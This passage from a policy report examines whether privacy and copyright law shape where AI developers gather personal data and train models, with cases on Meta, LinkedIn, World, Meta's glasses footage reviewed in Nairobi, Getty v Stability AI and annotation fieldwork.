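| United States | None required by federal law | None federally; state laws mainly cover data sales and advertising | Strict rules in a few states, notably Illinois and Texas | Mostly free | No general maximum |
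| Brazil | One of ten, including legitimate interest | Yes, if the use breaks the law | Sensitive; legitimate interest is not enough | Similar to the EU | 2% of Brazilian revenue, up to 50 million reais (about $9 million) per violation |
| India | Consent or a listed use; the act exempts what people publish about themselves | None, but people can withdraw consent | No special category | Allowed unless the government blocks a country | 2.5 billion rupees (about $28 million) |
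| Kenya | Consent or another basis, including legitimate interest | Yes, much as in the EU | Sensitive | Proof of safeguards, plus consent for sensitive data | 5 million shillings (about $39,000) or 1% of turnover, whichever is lower |

On paper, Kenya's privacy law is closer to the EU's than US law is. Kenya and the EU differ most in their maximum fines. The EU's maximum for Meta would be roughly $6.6 billion, based on its 2024 revenue of about $165 billion. Kenya's maximum is about equal to the combined annual earnings of eleven workers at Sama's delivery centres.

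India's law is weaker than the table suggests. The government published the implementing rules in November 2025, and the main duties apply only 18 months later. The act also contains an exemption written for the outsourcing industry. If a firm in India processes data about people outside India under a contract with a foreign client, it owes those people little beyond keeping their data secure.

The United States has no general federal privacy law, and state laws usually exclude information that is already public. It is therefore a low-protection jurisdiction at least for scraped text, but not for every kind of data. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a claim over face recognition in Illinois, where individuals can bring such claims themselves, and Meta paid Texas $1.4 billion in 2024 over similar conduct. The Federal Trade Commission's $5 billion penalty against Facebook in 2019 is larger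 than any fine under the GDPR.

European regulators have also imposed large fines, though mostly over data transfers and advertising. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises most big American technology companies because their European headquarters are in Dublin, fined Meta €1.2 billion in 2023 for sending data to the United States. It later fined TikTok €530 million. The orders that accompany such fines can remain unsettled long afterwards. The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling* (2026) reports that the commission was still deciding what to do about TikTok's transfers a year after the fine.

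With AI, the Irish regulator has relied mainly on talking to companies before they launch a product. The Data Protection Commission (2026) reports that these discussions increased significantly between 2021 and 2025. Woollacott (2026), in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*, reports that the regulator believes they significantly improved compliance. This is the regulator's assessment of its own method, but the histories of Meta and LinkedIn give it some support.

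### Europe's proposed rule for AI training

The EU may soon relax the rule that matters most for training. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's technology laws. According to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*, one clause would recognise developing and operating AI as a potential legitimate interest. Companies would still have to show they needed the data and weigh their interest against people's rights. In exchange, people would get an unconditional right to object.

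Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reports that the member states' compromise text of April 2026 explicitly opposed the clause. In September, *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026), published by the Hungarian technology association IVSZ, still called restoring the legal basis "the priority". But on 21 October the Council, which represents the member states, agreed a position that contains a version of the clause.

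KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a German guide to the text, explains that the new Article 88bis would let a company process personal data to develop or run an AI system on the basis of legitimate interest, without consent. Many companies already rely on that basis, but lawyers have disputed whether they may. Health records and other sensitive data could remain in a training set only as an incidental residue. A company that found such data would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, stop it from appearing in the model's output or reaching third parties.

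The Council's version gives people a weaker right to object than the Commission's. It replaces the unconditional right with the GDPR's existing one, under which people have to give reasons and a company can sometimes keep using the data anyway (Soares, 2026, *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage*). The Vienna privacy group noyb argues in *AI* (2026) that using data "in the context of AI" would automatically become lawful. KIberblick disagrees because the clause cites a legal basis that includes the balancing test. noyb has a better case on the safeguards, since the two articles the Council added would apply to any company even if the clause didn't mention them.

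The Council kept the GDPR's definition of personal data, which the Commission had wanted to narrow. White notes in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that Europe's data protection authorities had backed the member states on this. But KIberblick describes a new article on pseudonymised data, from which a company has removed names and other direct identifiers. Such data would no longer count as personal for a third party that can't work out who the people are, but a contractor that processes data on a client's behalf would stay under the GDPR in every case. A developer could therefore buy a pseudonymised dataset from another firm with few obligations, while an annotation company that labelled the same files for a client would still have all of its GDPR obligations.

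None of this is law yet. Rudl expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February 2027 and then negotiate with the Council (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). Rudl also reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's text, whereas noyb says it passed with Germany's support. Germany's known objections concern trade secrets, cookie banners and the lack of an impact assessment, so it may well have supported the training clause.

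If the clause survives, European law on training will have moved closer to American law. A developer would then have less reason to exclude Europeans or to offer them anything it doesn't offer Americans.

### The same company in different countries

Meta trained its models on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts in the United States first, and had acknowledged doing so by September 2023. It gave Americans no form for objecting, and they could keep new posts out of training only by not making them public.

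In May 2024 Meta told Europeans that it would start using their posts to train AI on 26 June, and offered them an objection form. The privacy group noyb filed complaints in 11 countries, the Irish regulator asked for a delay, and Meta paused the plan on 14 June. In December the EU's data protection authorities said in a joint opinion that legitimate interest could justify training in some circumstances. Meta began on 27 May 2025, four days after a court in Cologne refused a consumer group's request to stop it. Europeans can still object, and the form no longer requires a reason.

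On 2 July 2024, Brazil's regulator ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' posts or face a fine of 50,000 reais (about $9,000) a day. A year of fines would have come to about $3.3 million, but Meta complied and withdrew some of its AI tools from Brazil. The regulator lifted the order on 30 August, after Meta agreed to notify users, simplify the objection form and leave out the data of people under 18.

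Meta gave Australians no such form. In September 2024 its global privacy director, Melinda Claybaugh, confirmed to a Senate inquiry that the company had used Australian adults' public posts going back to 2007. Claybaugh attributed the European option to Europe's legal situation, which is rare direct evidence that a company treated users differently because of a difference in law.

LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, followed a similar sequence. In September 2024 users in the United States and most other countries discovered a setting, already switched on, that let the company train generative models on their profiles and posts. LinkedIn had left out the EU, and it soon suspended the practice in Britain after the country's privacy regulator raised concerns. On 3 November 2025 it extended the setting to the EU, Britain, Switzerland, Canada and Hong Kong, again switched on by default. Switching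 it off stops future use but doesn't undo past training.

| | Meta: public posts | LinkedIn: profiles and posts |
|---|---|---|
| United States | In use by September 2023; no objection form | On by default by September 2024; opt-out |
| European Union | Paused June 2024, started May 2025; objection form | Started November 2025; on by default; opt-out |
| Brazil | Suspended July to August 2024; objection form | As in the United States |
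| Australia | In use by September 2024; no objection form | As in the United States |

The pattern doesn't follow income. Brazil is much poorer than Australia, yet its users got a right to refuse that Australians lacked. It seems to depend on enforcement as well as the wording of the law. Britain kept the GDPR almost word for word after leaving the EU, but Meta announced in September 2024 that it would resume training on British posts, eight months before it started in the EU. The British regulator had neither approved nor blocked the plan.

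The delay under the stricter rules prevented hardly any data collection, because Meta's archive went back 17 years and all of it was still there when the pause ended. Whether users have to opt out or opt in matters far more. If 5% of users would fill in an objection form and 10% would agree if asked, a company would get data from 95% of its users under an opt-out system and 10% under an opt-in system. Both companies chose an opt-out in Europe, and the Council's text would confirm their legal basis for it.

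### Iris scans for cash

Some data has to be collected in person. World, formerly Worldcoin, a project co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, scans people's irises with a metal sphere called an Orb to prove that an online account belongs to a real, unique person. In its early years, it also asked people to let it keep the images, which it used to train its iris-recognition software.

World, which scans people's irises, did much of its early testing in poor countries, including Kenya, Sudan and Indonesia. After its public launch in July 2023, people in Nairobi stood in long queues to be scanned in return for cryptocurrency tokens worth about $50. About 350,000 Kenyans had signed up when the government suspended the scans little more than a week after the launch.

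In May 2025 Kenya's High Court ruled that World had broken the country's Data Protection Act. World had not done the required risk assessment, and it had used a financial inducement to obtain consent. The judge gave it seven days to erase the biometric data it had collected from Kenyans, under the regulator's supervision. Erasing that data is a heavier penalty than a $39,000 fine for a company whose business is collecting iris scans.

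World is a less clear case of a company collecting sensitive data where privacy law is weak than it first appears, because it also set up in Spain, Portugal and Germany, under the GDPR. When Spain's regulator halted the iris scans in March 2024, World had enrolled about 400,000 people there, roughly 0.8% of the population, compared with about 0.6% in Kenya. Spain allowed World to operate for much longer, so the higher share doesn't show that Spaniards were keener to enrol, but strict privacy law was not enough to keep the company out.

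World limited its rollout in the United States, even though privacy law is weaker there. It scanned some Americans but would not give them tokens until May 2025, because it was unclear how financial regulators would treat a new cryptocurrency. If World engaged in regulatory arbitrage, it was responding to securities law at least as much as privacy law.

The same payment affects people differently depending on their income. Fifty dollars is a small bonus in Madrid but was about a week's pay for many people in Nairobi. In January 2025, Brazil's regulator banned World from paying for scans on the ground that money can interfere with free consent. Authorities in Indonesia, the Philippines and Thailand also stopped or restricted World that year. Several of the strictest responses thus came from countries where a developer might have expected weak privacy enforcement.

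### Filming housework and factory work for robots

Robot developers face a data shortage that language-model developers didn't, because the web contains little first-person footage of people doing ordinary jobs with their hands. They have begun paying people to record such footage.

Micro1, a Californian company, recruits people in more than 50 countries, including Nigeria, India and Argentina, to film their chores with a phone strapped to their head. *MIT Technology Review* reported in 2026 that Micro1 paid about $15 an hour, far above typical pay in Nigeria. Workers had to keep faces and personal details out of the footage, but they knew little about which robot companies would buy it or how long those companies would keep it. Employees of the annotation company Objectways in Karur, southern India, fold towels on camera for American clients, according to the *Los Angeles Times*.

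Factories also supply footage. In 2025 the start-up Build AI released Egocentric-10K, 10,000 hours of video from cameras worn by more than 2,000 factory workers. An employee whose manager hands out head cameras can't refuse as easily as someone offered $15 an hour to film their own kitchen, so European regulators rarely accept consent as a legal basis between employer and employee. That makes such recording harder to arrange in Europe than in places where regulators have not addressed the question.

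Wages and the need for varied data still mostly explain where developers collect it. In 2024 Tesla advertised jobs in California for people to perform movements in motion-capture suits, at up to $48 an hour, about three times Micro1's rate. A robot trained only on data from Californian kitchens may fail in kitchens elsewhere, so developers want data from homes in many countries, regardless of the law there.

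The best hint that the law affects where developers collect data comes from within the United States. In March 2026, the delivery company DoorDash launched an app that pays couriers to film everyday tasks, but excluded California, Colorado, New York City and Seattle. All four have special rules for gig workers, and California and Colorado also have general privacy laws. The gig-work rules are the more likely reason for the exclusions, because DoorDash included many other states with privacy laws.

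### The footage from Meta's glasses

Ray-Ban Meta glasses have a camera, a microphone and an AI assistant that answers questions about what the wearer sees. On 27 February 2026 the Swedish newspapers *Svenska Dagbladet* and *Göteborgs-Posten* reported that annotators at Sama in Nairobi were watching clips recorded by the glasses. The clips came from buyers of the glasses but also showed partners, relatives and strangers.

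The annotators drew outlines around objects, described scenes and checked whether the assistant had answered correctly. According to The Decoder's *Meta sends private AI glasses footage to Kenya with few safeguards*, they told the newspapers they had seen people leaving the bathroom naked, undressing and having sex, as well as bank cards that the wearer had filmed by accident. They also read transcripts of conversations about crimes and protests. Software was supposed to blur faces first, but a former Meta employee said it sometimes failed in poor light.

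Accounts differ on whether the wearers had agreed to this. Fortune (2026) attributes the footage to users who had opted into sharing data for AI training. According to The Decoder, the assistant processes speech and images automatically, users can't turn that off, and Meta's terms allow it to pass the data to others. UploadVR notes that Apple asks for permission before people review Siri recordings and that Google lets Gemini users opt out, while Meta AI offered no opt-out. Meta says that recordings stay on the device unless the wearer shares them, and that contractors sometimes review what people share with Meta AI (BBC, quoted in TechRound). The accounts are compatible if asking the assistant a question counts as sharing, though wearers might not expect that and bystanders have no say in it.

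The rules on sending the footage to Kenya depended on where it came from:

- For people in the EU, the GDPR allows free transfers only to countries whose privacy law the Commission has formally judged adequate. Kenya is not among them, although talks began in May 2024. Meta would have needed another safeguard, such as a standard contract. Petra Wierup, a lawyer at the Swedish regulator, told the newspapers that where Meta is responsible for the data, the same protection must extend to subcontractors outside the EU.
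- For Americans, no general federal law restricted the transfer. A rule that took effect in April 2025 limits bulk transfers of sensitive data to six countries, including China and Russia. Kenya is not on the list, though Venezuela, another important source of annotators, was when the rule took effect.

It is unclear how much of the footage came from Europe. Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at noyb, said that if this happened in Europe, Meta lacked both transparency and a legal basis.

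Cheap labour and a working relationship with Sama since 2017 explain the choice of Kenya better than avoiding privacy law, the motive often given. Kenya's data protection act covers any company established there that processes personal data in the country, even if the people in the footage live in Texas or Stockholm. India exempts its outsourcing companies from most such duties, so a developer that wanted to avoid privacy law at the labelling stage would have picked Bengaluru over Nairobi. Keeping European footage in Europe would have avoided the GDPR's transfer rules. Sending footage to Kenya still weakened protection in practice, because a person filmed in Sweden could hardly discover that a clip had reached Nairobi, let alone complain about it there.

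Kenya's regulator opened an investigation into Meta's smart glasses on its own initiative, covering training as well as recording (Ngugi, 2026, *Kenya Opens Probe Into Meta Ray-Ban Smart Glasses Over Privacy*). The investigation was already under way when Meta ended its contract with Sama. TechCabal's *Kenyan rights group wants Meta's smart glasses footage investigated* reports that The Oversight Lab asked the regulator to examine whether Meta was unlawfully using the footage for training.

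Buyers of Meta's glasses sued the company in federal court in California in March 2026. *'Feeding the beast'* (Hong, 2026) sets out their argument that Meta advertised the glasses as "designed for privacy, controlled by you" while sending recordings to contractors who could watch them. This is essentially a false advertising claim, which suits the United States, where companies may do a great deal with personal data as long as they don't mislead people about it.

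On 31 August the plaintiffs added bystanders to the case. According to the amended complaint, even someone who noticed the glasses and agreed to be filmed had not agreed to have people overseas inspect the footage. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta Hit With Sweeping New Claims*, quotes its broader claim that "no bystanders anywhere" had a chance to consent. The bystanders did not buy the glasses or rely on advertising, so they need a privacy right of their own. Law360's *Meta Smart Glasses Suit Will Test Privacy Law For Bystanders* considers it an open question whether existing law gives them one. MediaPost's *Lawsuits Mount Over Meta's Smart Glasses* (2026) reports that more than 70 users are suing. The court has consolidated the suits. Meta disputes the allegations and has promised to fight them.

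European cases address training more directly. On 26 November 2026, Dutch groups asked a court in Amsterdam to halt sales of the glasses and bar Meta from training AI on recordings of people in the Netherlands. Soares expects a ruling by 24 December. In October, the EU's data protection authorities had said in a non-binding statement that makers of smart glasses can't shift their legal duties onto wearers. A Dutch order would protect people based on where they were recorded, so it would apply whether the annotators worked in Nairobi or Amsterdam. It would be hard to enforce, because outsiders can't easily tell whose faces were used to train a model.

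### Where the text on the web comes from

All these cases concern particular products, but most of the personal data in a language model comes from scraped web pages. The claim that developers collect more personal data where privacy law is weaker fits web scraping poorly.

Jesse Dodge and colleagues audited C4, a collection of English web text that Google used to train its T5 model, in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021). About 51% of the pages they sampled were hosted on servers in the United States. India, which has one of the world's largest English-speaking populations, had only 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria and the Philippines each had 0.1% as many or less.

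The United States had about 4.3% of the world's population when the pages were collected in 2019, so its location quotient, the measure used earlier for annotators, is about 12. India had about 18% of the population and 1.7% of the pages, a quotient of about 0.1. Neither country had a general privacy law at the time, yet the collection contained about 120 times as many pages per person from the United States as from India. Language explains only part of this gap. If India had 40% as many English speakers as the United States, it had about a twelfth as many pages per English speaker. Many Indian sites use American servers, so these figures exaggerate the difference, but probably not enough to reverse it.

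Image datasets show the same concentration. *No Classification without Representation* (Shreya Shankar and colleagues, 2017) estimated that 45% of the pictures in ImageNet came from the United States, about 2% from India and 1% from China. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video* (Shayne Longpre and colleagues, 2024) audited nearly 4,000 public datasets and found that organisations in North America and Europe had produced 93% of the text, while those in Africa and South America had produced less than 0.2%. The audit is weaker evidence about whose data developers use, because it traced who assembled each dataset, and a university in Boston can assemble recordings of people in Accra.

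Developers take the largest share of their web data from the United States, which has weak privacy law, but these audits don't show whether the law is the reason. Americans write a large share of the English web and founded most of the companies that scrape it, which would produce the same result under any law. The concentration was also already present in ImageNet, whose makers gathered its pictures around 2009, long before the GDPR widened the gap between European and American rules.

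A better comparison would be between scraped pages about similar people, in similar languages, under different privacy laws, such as those of Ireland and the United States. But scrapers usually collect everything they can reach and filter it by language and quality, not by where the people mentioned live. A Dubliner's blog on an American server is probably treated the same way as a Bostonian's. The GDPR may apply only to the Dubliner's blog, but the developer often has no practical way to tell the two apart.

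Paid collection could change where developers gather personal data. They already have most of the public English web but lack speech in less common languages and video of ordinary homes and workplaces. Much of that material is in India, Nigeria and Indonesia. Companies will go there because the data is scarce elsewhere, even if privacy law plays no part in the choice. The people they record will then depend on regulators whose largest possible fine may be less than the cost of the cameras.

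## Does copyright law decide where models are trained?

Copyright law depends on where the copying happens, so it gives developers a clearer reason to choose one country over another than privacy law does. Several countries have copyright exceptions that cover AI training. But the biggest clusters of AI chips are in the United States, where the law on training is less certain than in Japan or Singapore, so copyright law is probably not the reason they are there.

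### The law of the place where copying happens

Copyright is territorial. Under the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, nearly every country protects a photograph taken in Leeds, but each country's law covers only what people do within its borders. If a company copies the photograph onto a server in Tokyo, Japanese law determines whether that copy infringes, even if the company is based in London.

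Training involves several rounds of copying. A developer downloads works to a server, cleans and stores them, and then loads them in batches into the chips' memory. These steps can take place in different countries. A company that scraped the web in Frankfurt and trained its model in Tokyo would still need to justify the Frankfurt copies under German law. To rely on Japanese law alone, it would have to download the works in Japan too. This is easy enough, because a text collection of 15 trillion tokens takes up about 60 terabytes and fits on a few hard drives.

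The steps in developing a model can be spread across several countries, as they were for the image generator Stable Diffusion. LAION, a non-profit in Hamburg, compiled the list of links to captioned images. Researchers in Munich helped design the model, and Stability AI, a London company, paid for rented chips in the United States. When a photographer sued LAION over the copies it had made to check captions against images, German courts applied German law and ruled for LAION, but the ruling did not apply to the copies made later in the United States.

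### Five sets of rules

Most of the exceptions concern text and data mining, which means using software to find patterns in large collections of material.

| | Commercial training without permission | Can the owner refuse? | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Allowed | No general right | No unreasonable harm to the owner |
| Singapore | Allowed | No, not even by contract | Lawful access; no knowing use of pirated copies |
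| European Union | Generally allowed, though its top court has not ruled | Yes | Lawful access |
| United States | Depends on fair use, case by case | No general right | Pirated sources and harm to the market count against the developer |
| United Kingdom | No exception | Permission normally needed | Exception for non-commercial research only |

Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act, in force since 2019, lets anyone copy a work for data analysis if the purpose is not to enjoy the thoughts or feelings it expresses. A company that uses a novel to train a model on word patterns isn't enjoying the novel in this sense. Under Japanese government guidance from 2024, a developer can't rely on the exception if it copies a database that the owner sells for data analysis, or if it fine-tunes a model to reproduce the expression in particular works.

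Singapore's exception, in section 244 of its Copyright Act 2021, is stricter about sources. A developer may not bypass a paywall or knowingly copy from pirated material. However, a website cannot override the exception in its terms and conditions.

The EU has two copyright exceptions, one for research organisations and one, in Article 4 of its 2019 copyright directive, for everyone else. Owners can opt out of the second, usually with a machine-readable notice on their website. *The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a policy brief funded by Meta, calls the opt-out balanced but argues that it gives up some of the economic gains of an unrestricted exception. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) found that opt-outs had closed about 5% of the text in the C4 web collection to AI crawlers, but 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources.

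American copyright law has no specific exception for AI training, so courts apply fair use, which weighs the purpose of the copying, the kind of work copied, the amount used and the effect on the work's market. In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled for developers on different grounds. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training on lawfully bought books was fair use but keeping a library of pirated ones was not. Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors who sued had produced too little evidence of harm to their market, but he warned that many other developers would lose.

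In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld a ruling against Ross Intelligence, which had trained a legal search service on material from Westlaw, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides With Thomson Reuters In Battle Over AI Training* (2026). The court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, but Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that lawyers expect to test the court's reasoning in pending AI suits almost immediately. Ross's position is weaker than that of a company training a general chatbot, because Ross had built a direct rival to Westlaw.

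Britain is the strictest of the five for commercial developers. In December 2024 its government proposed an exception with an opt-out, similar to the EU's, partly because it thought legal uncertainty was discouraging developers from training there. The government dropped its preference for that plan in March 2026, after protests from musicians, writers and other artists.

A developer that chose a country for its copyright law alone would therefore train in Japan or Singapore. American law may turn out to be nearly as permissive, but a company that loses a lawsuit there can owe up to $150,000 for each work it wilfully infringed.

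### Getty Images v Stability AI

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in London in 2023, alleging that it had copied millions of Getty's pictures to train Stable Diffusion. Stability said the training had happened outside the UK. In December 2023 the High Court refused to dismiss the claim, because the evidence about where the training took place was unclear enough to need a trial.

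At the trial in June 2025, Getty accepted that there was no evidence of any training in Britain and abandoned its claim about training, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*. The court therefore never decided whether training on copyrighted works infringes British copyright. The University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) concludes that AI companies can escape British copyright law by training models abroad.

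Getty's remaining copyright claim concerned the finished model. British law has long restricted the import of infringing copies, such as records pressed abroad without permission. Getty argued that offering the model in Britain was unlawful because making it there would have infringed Getty's copyright (Adde, 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*). If the court had agreed, a developer that wanted to distribute its model in Britain would have gained little by training it elsewhere.

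In November 2025 Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted part of this argument. She held that an "article" under the import rules can be intangible, so a downloaded file could count. But an infringing copy must at some point contain a copy of the work, and she found that Stable Diffusion's weights (the numbers adjusted during training) never contained one, as Latham & Watkins' *Getty Images v. Stability AI* (2025) explains. Getty won only a narrow trade mark claim, because some generated images carried versions of its watermark.

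A week later, a Munich court took a different view of what a model contains, holding that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics of nine German songs and that this counted as reproducing them. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, since a model can memorise a famous lyric without storing most of the photographs it was trained on. But if a model does contain copies, a developer that trains it in one country and moves it to another moves the copies too.

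The judge allowed Getty to appeal on the import claim and recorded in her order that she had not ruled on training, according to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*. Hogan Lovells lists the appeal as pending, and Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* previewed the Court of Appeal hearing. A win for Getty would mainly threaten companies that let people in Britain download their models. A company that keeps its model on an American server and sends British users only the answers probably isn't importing anything, so it could still benefit from having trained abroad.

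In January 2025 the House of Lords tried to close this gap by voting for an amendment that would have made developers follow British copyright law if their models had a link to the UK, wherever the copying took place. The government had the amendment removed in the House of Commons.

### The EU's answer to training abroad

The EU adopted such a rule in Article 53 of its AI Act, which requires anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for respecting opt-outs, which they must also be able to identify. Providers must also publish a summary of their training data. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026.

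Article 53 doesn't specify where training has to happen for its copyright duty to apply. According to Recital 106, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, the duty applies wherever the copying took place. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality* explains that this is meant to stop a provider from gaining an advantage in the EU by training under laxer rules. MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025) explicitly describes the recital as a measure against regulatory arbitrage.

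Lawyers disagree about whether a recital can extend EU copyright rules to training outside the EU. The EU's Court of Justice has held repeatedly that recitals have no binding force and can't contradict the articles they introduce. Quintais (2025), in *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality*, sees a conflict between copyright law, which regulates training where it happens, and the AI Act, which tries to regulate training outside the EU. A provider that trained in Japan could argue that it already complies with EU copyright law, because that law doesn't apply to copies made in Japan.

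Article 53 can be read as a condition for selling a product. The EU can refuse to admit a toy because of how a factory abroad made it, without claiming to govern the factory. On this reading, the copying in Japan remains lawful, but the provider can't sell the resulting model in Europe unless it respected European opt-outs. Article 53 specifically names the opt-outs, and the duty to respect them would achieve little if a provider could avoid it by renting servers in another country. Recital 106 then settles an ambiguity in the article rather than contradicting it. This seems the better reading, but it gives copyright owners limited help. They can complain to the Commission, but they can't claim damages for a breach of Article 53 alone, because the breach is not in itself an infringement.

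The duty's effect on a developer's choice depends on the penalty. Suppose that training on opted-out material would raise the developer's worldwide revenue by 1%. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the chance of paying 3% were one in ten, the expected cost would be 0.3% of revenue, and the developer would gain by ignoring the opt-outs. But the Commission can also order a model off the market. If Europe brought in 20% of revenue, a one-in-ten chance of losing that income for a year would have an expected cost of 2%, and respecting the opt-outs would be cheaper.

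No EU court has ruled on the recital. The closest case is *Like Company v Google*, the first on generative AI to reach the Court of Justice. A Hungarian publisher complained that Google's Gemini chatbot had reused its articles, including one about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. Gemini's summary of that article described a 25-metre pool that the article never mentioned (Rijo, 2026, *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*). The European Copyright Society, a group of academics, urged the judges to be cautious because the facts were unclear.

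On 3 November 2026 the court's adviser, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, recommended that the judges not answer the questions about training. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) calls them hypothetical because nothing shows that Google trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. Getty had lost its training claim over a similar gap in the evidence, since outsiders rarely know what a developer copied or where. Szpunar's provisional view is nevertheless that the text and data mining exception generally permits training. The opinion does not bind the judges, according to the press release *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026). Szpunar also treats the reach of EU law over training abroad as hypothetical, so the judges could decide the case without settling that question.

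If the judges share Szpunar's view of the exception, a developer would have less to gain by leaving Europe. Training in Japan would still let it use material whose owners had opted out, but training in Europe would be just as lawful for everything else.

### Copyright against chips and power

Countries' shares of AI computing power don't match how generous their copyright exceptions are. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), collected data on about 500 systems and found that the United States had 75% of their combined performance and China 15%. Japan had only a small share, although its copyright exception is generous. The sample covers perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the world's AI computing power, but the American lead is too large for gaps in the data to explain.

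Singapore is an even clearer example. Its copyright exception took effect in November 2021, while the government had paused new data centres because they used so much electricity and land. Developers built across the border in the Malaysian state of Johor instead, although Malaysia has no comparable exception. Many of those centres run ordinary cloud services, so their location is only partial evidence of where companies train models.

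Copyright has little influence on where the largest models are trained, although rough figures suggest it can matter as much as the price of power. A training run that draws 100 megawatts for 90 days uses 216,000 megawatt-hours. That electricity costs about $13 million at $60 per megawatt-hour and $26 million at $120, a difference of $13 million. A 1% chance of paying a $1.5 billion copyright claim has an expected cost of $15 million. The $1.5 billion is the size of Anthropic's settlement, and the other inputs are illustrative.

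Delay is much more expensive. A cluster of that size has about 70,000 chips, worth $2.1 billion at $30,000 each. If they lose a quarter of their value every year, a six-month wait for a grid connection costs about $260 million. That wait would be worthwhile only if moving cut the developer's chance of a $1.5 billion claim by more than 17 percentage points. Moving only the training run might not reduce the risk that much. Anthropic's settlement concerned pirated books the company had downloaded and kept, so where it trained its models made no difference to that claim.

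Smaller developers have more freedom to choose where they train because they rent their chips, often from a cloud company with data centres in several countries. They can switch between data centres without building anything. If copyright arbitrage happens, it is most likely among companies like Stability. Yet Stability trained in the United States, where Amazon had the chips, even though the law was safer in Japan.

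Companies do move training abroad when the law keeps them from getting something they need at home. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in South-East Asian data centres to use Nvidia chips that American export controls kept out of China. This is regulatory arbitrage, but it is a response to export controls on chips rather than to copyright law.

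Companies' public statements are harder to interpret because most of them are lobbying. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that America would lose the AI race to China if its developers couldn't rely on fair use. Project DISCO, a blog run by a technology trade association, warned before the *Like Company* hearing that limits on data mining could cost Europe €1.2 trillion in economic output. Both claims came from interested parties, and neither shows that a company has moved a training run. Announcements of new data centres usually give other reasons. When OpenAI presented its Norwegian project in 2025, it cited hydropower, a cool climate and local industry, but a company would be unlikely to say publicly that it had chosen a country for its weak copyright law.

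Technology executives had argued that a copyright exception would attract billions of dollars in investment to Australia. The government ruled one out in October 2025, and less than two months later OpenAI and the Australian company NextDC announced plans for a A$7 billion data centre in Sydney. This shows that a country can attract AI data centres without an exception, but not that strict copyright law is harmless to training, because a data centre in Sydney can run models trained in Texas.

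Copyright may have more effect on people who can't move their work abroad. A university in a strict country has to follow that country's copyright law, while a company can make its copies on cloud servers in Tokyo. Christian Handke, Lucie Guibault and Joan-Josep Vallbé found in *Copyright's Impact on Data Mining in Academic Research* (2021) that data mining made up a smaller share of research in countries where academics needed the copyright owners' consent. Their study didn't cover commercial AI, and other differences between the countries could explain part of the result.

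## Who decides what a label says, the rater or the client?

A reward model learns from raters' choices, but researchers disagree about whose values those choices express. Some argue that raters bring their own sense of what is rude, harmful or helpful, so a client that hires in Nairobi or Manila will get a different model from one that hires in Ohio. Others argue that the client determines the labels by writing the guidelines, screening applicants and rejecting labels that don't match what it wanted, so the model would come out much the same wherever the raters lived.

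Researchers who observed annotators at work saw them defer to clients. Other researchers asked people in many countries for their own opinions and found that the answers varied by place. Both findings can be right because the opinion studies left out most of the pressure that annotators work under.

### Fieldwork in Argentina, Bulgaria and Venezuela

Much of the evidence for the client's influence comes from the sociologist Milagros Miceli. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020) draws on several weeks of fieldwork in 2019 at annotation companies in Buenos Aires and Sofia, and on 24 interviews with annotators, managers and engineers. The Buenos Aires company employed about 200 people, mostly from very poor neighbourhoods. The Sofia company gave freelance work to about 60 refugees and migrants from the Middle East. When the researchers asked what "quality"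 meant, people at both companies said, in different words, that it meant doing what the client expects.

One client in Sofia wanted faces sorted by sex, age and ethnicity. Its seven ethnic categories included "Caucasian", "Latino" and "Afroamerican", and separate categories for Chinese, Japanese and Korean faces. The annotators called the work easy, though the researchers had expected them to struggle with it, and the project manager said nobody had asked him a question about it.

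A project in Buenos Aires came close to an experiment, because the client let the annotators invent their own categories for vehicles filmed at a petrol station. The annotation company's quality analyst said the team tried to guess what the client would value most. The company had a particular reason to please the client because it was competing for a contract, and types of vehicle are a poor test of moral values. Still, the client influenced the labels without writing any guidelines.

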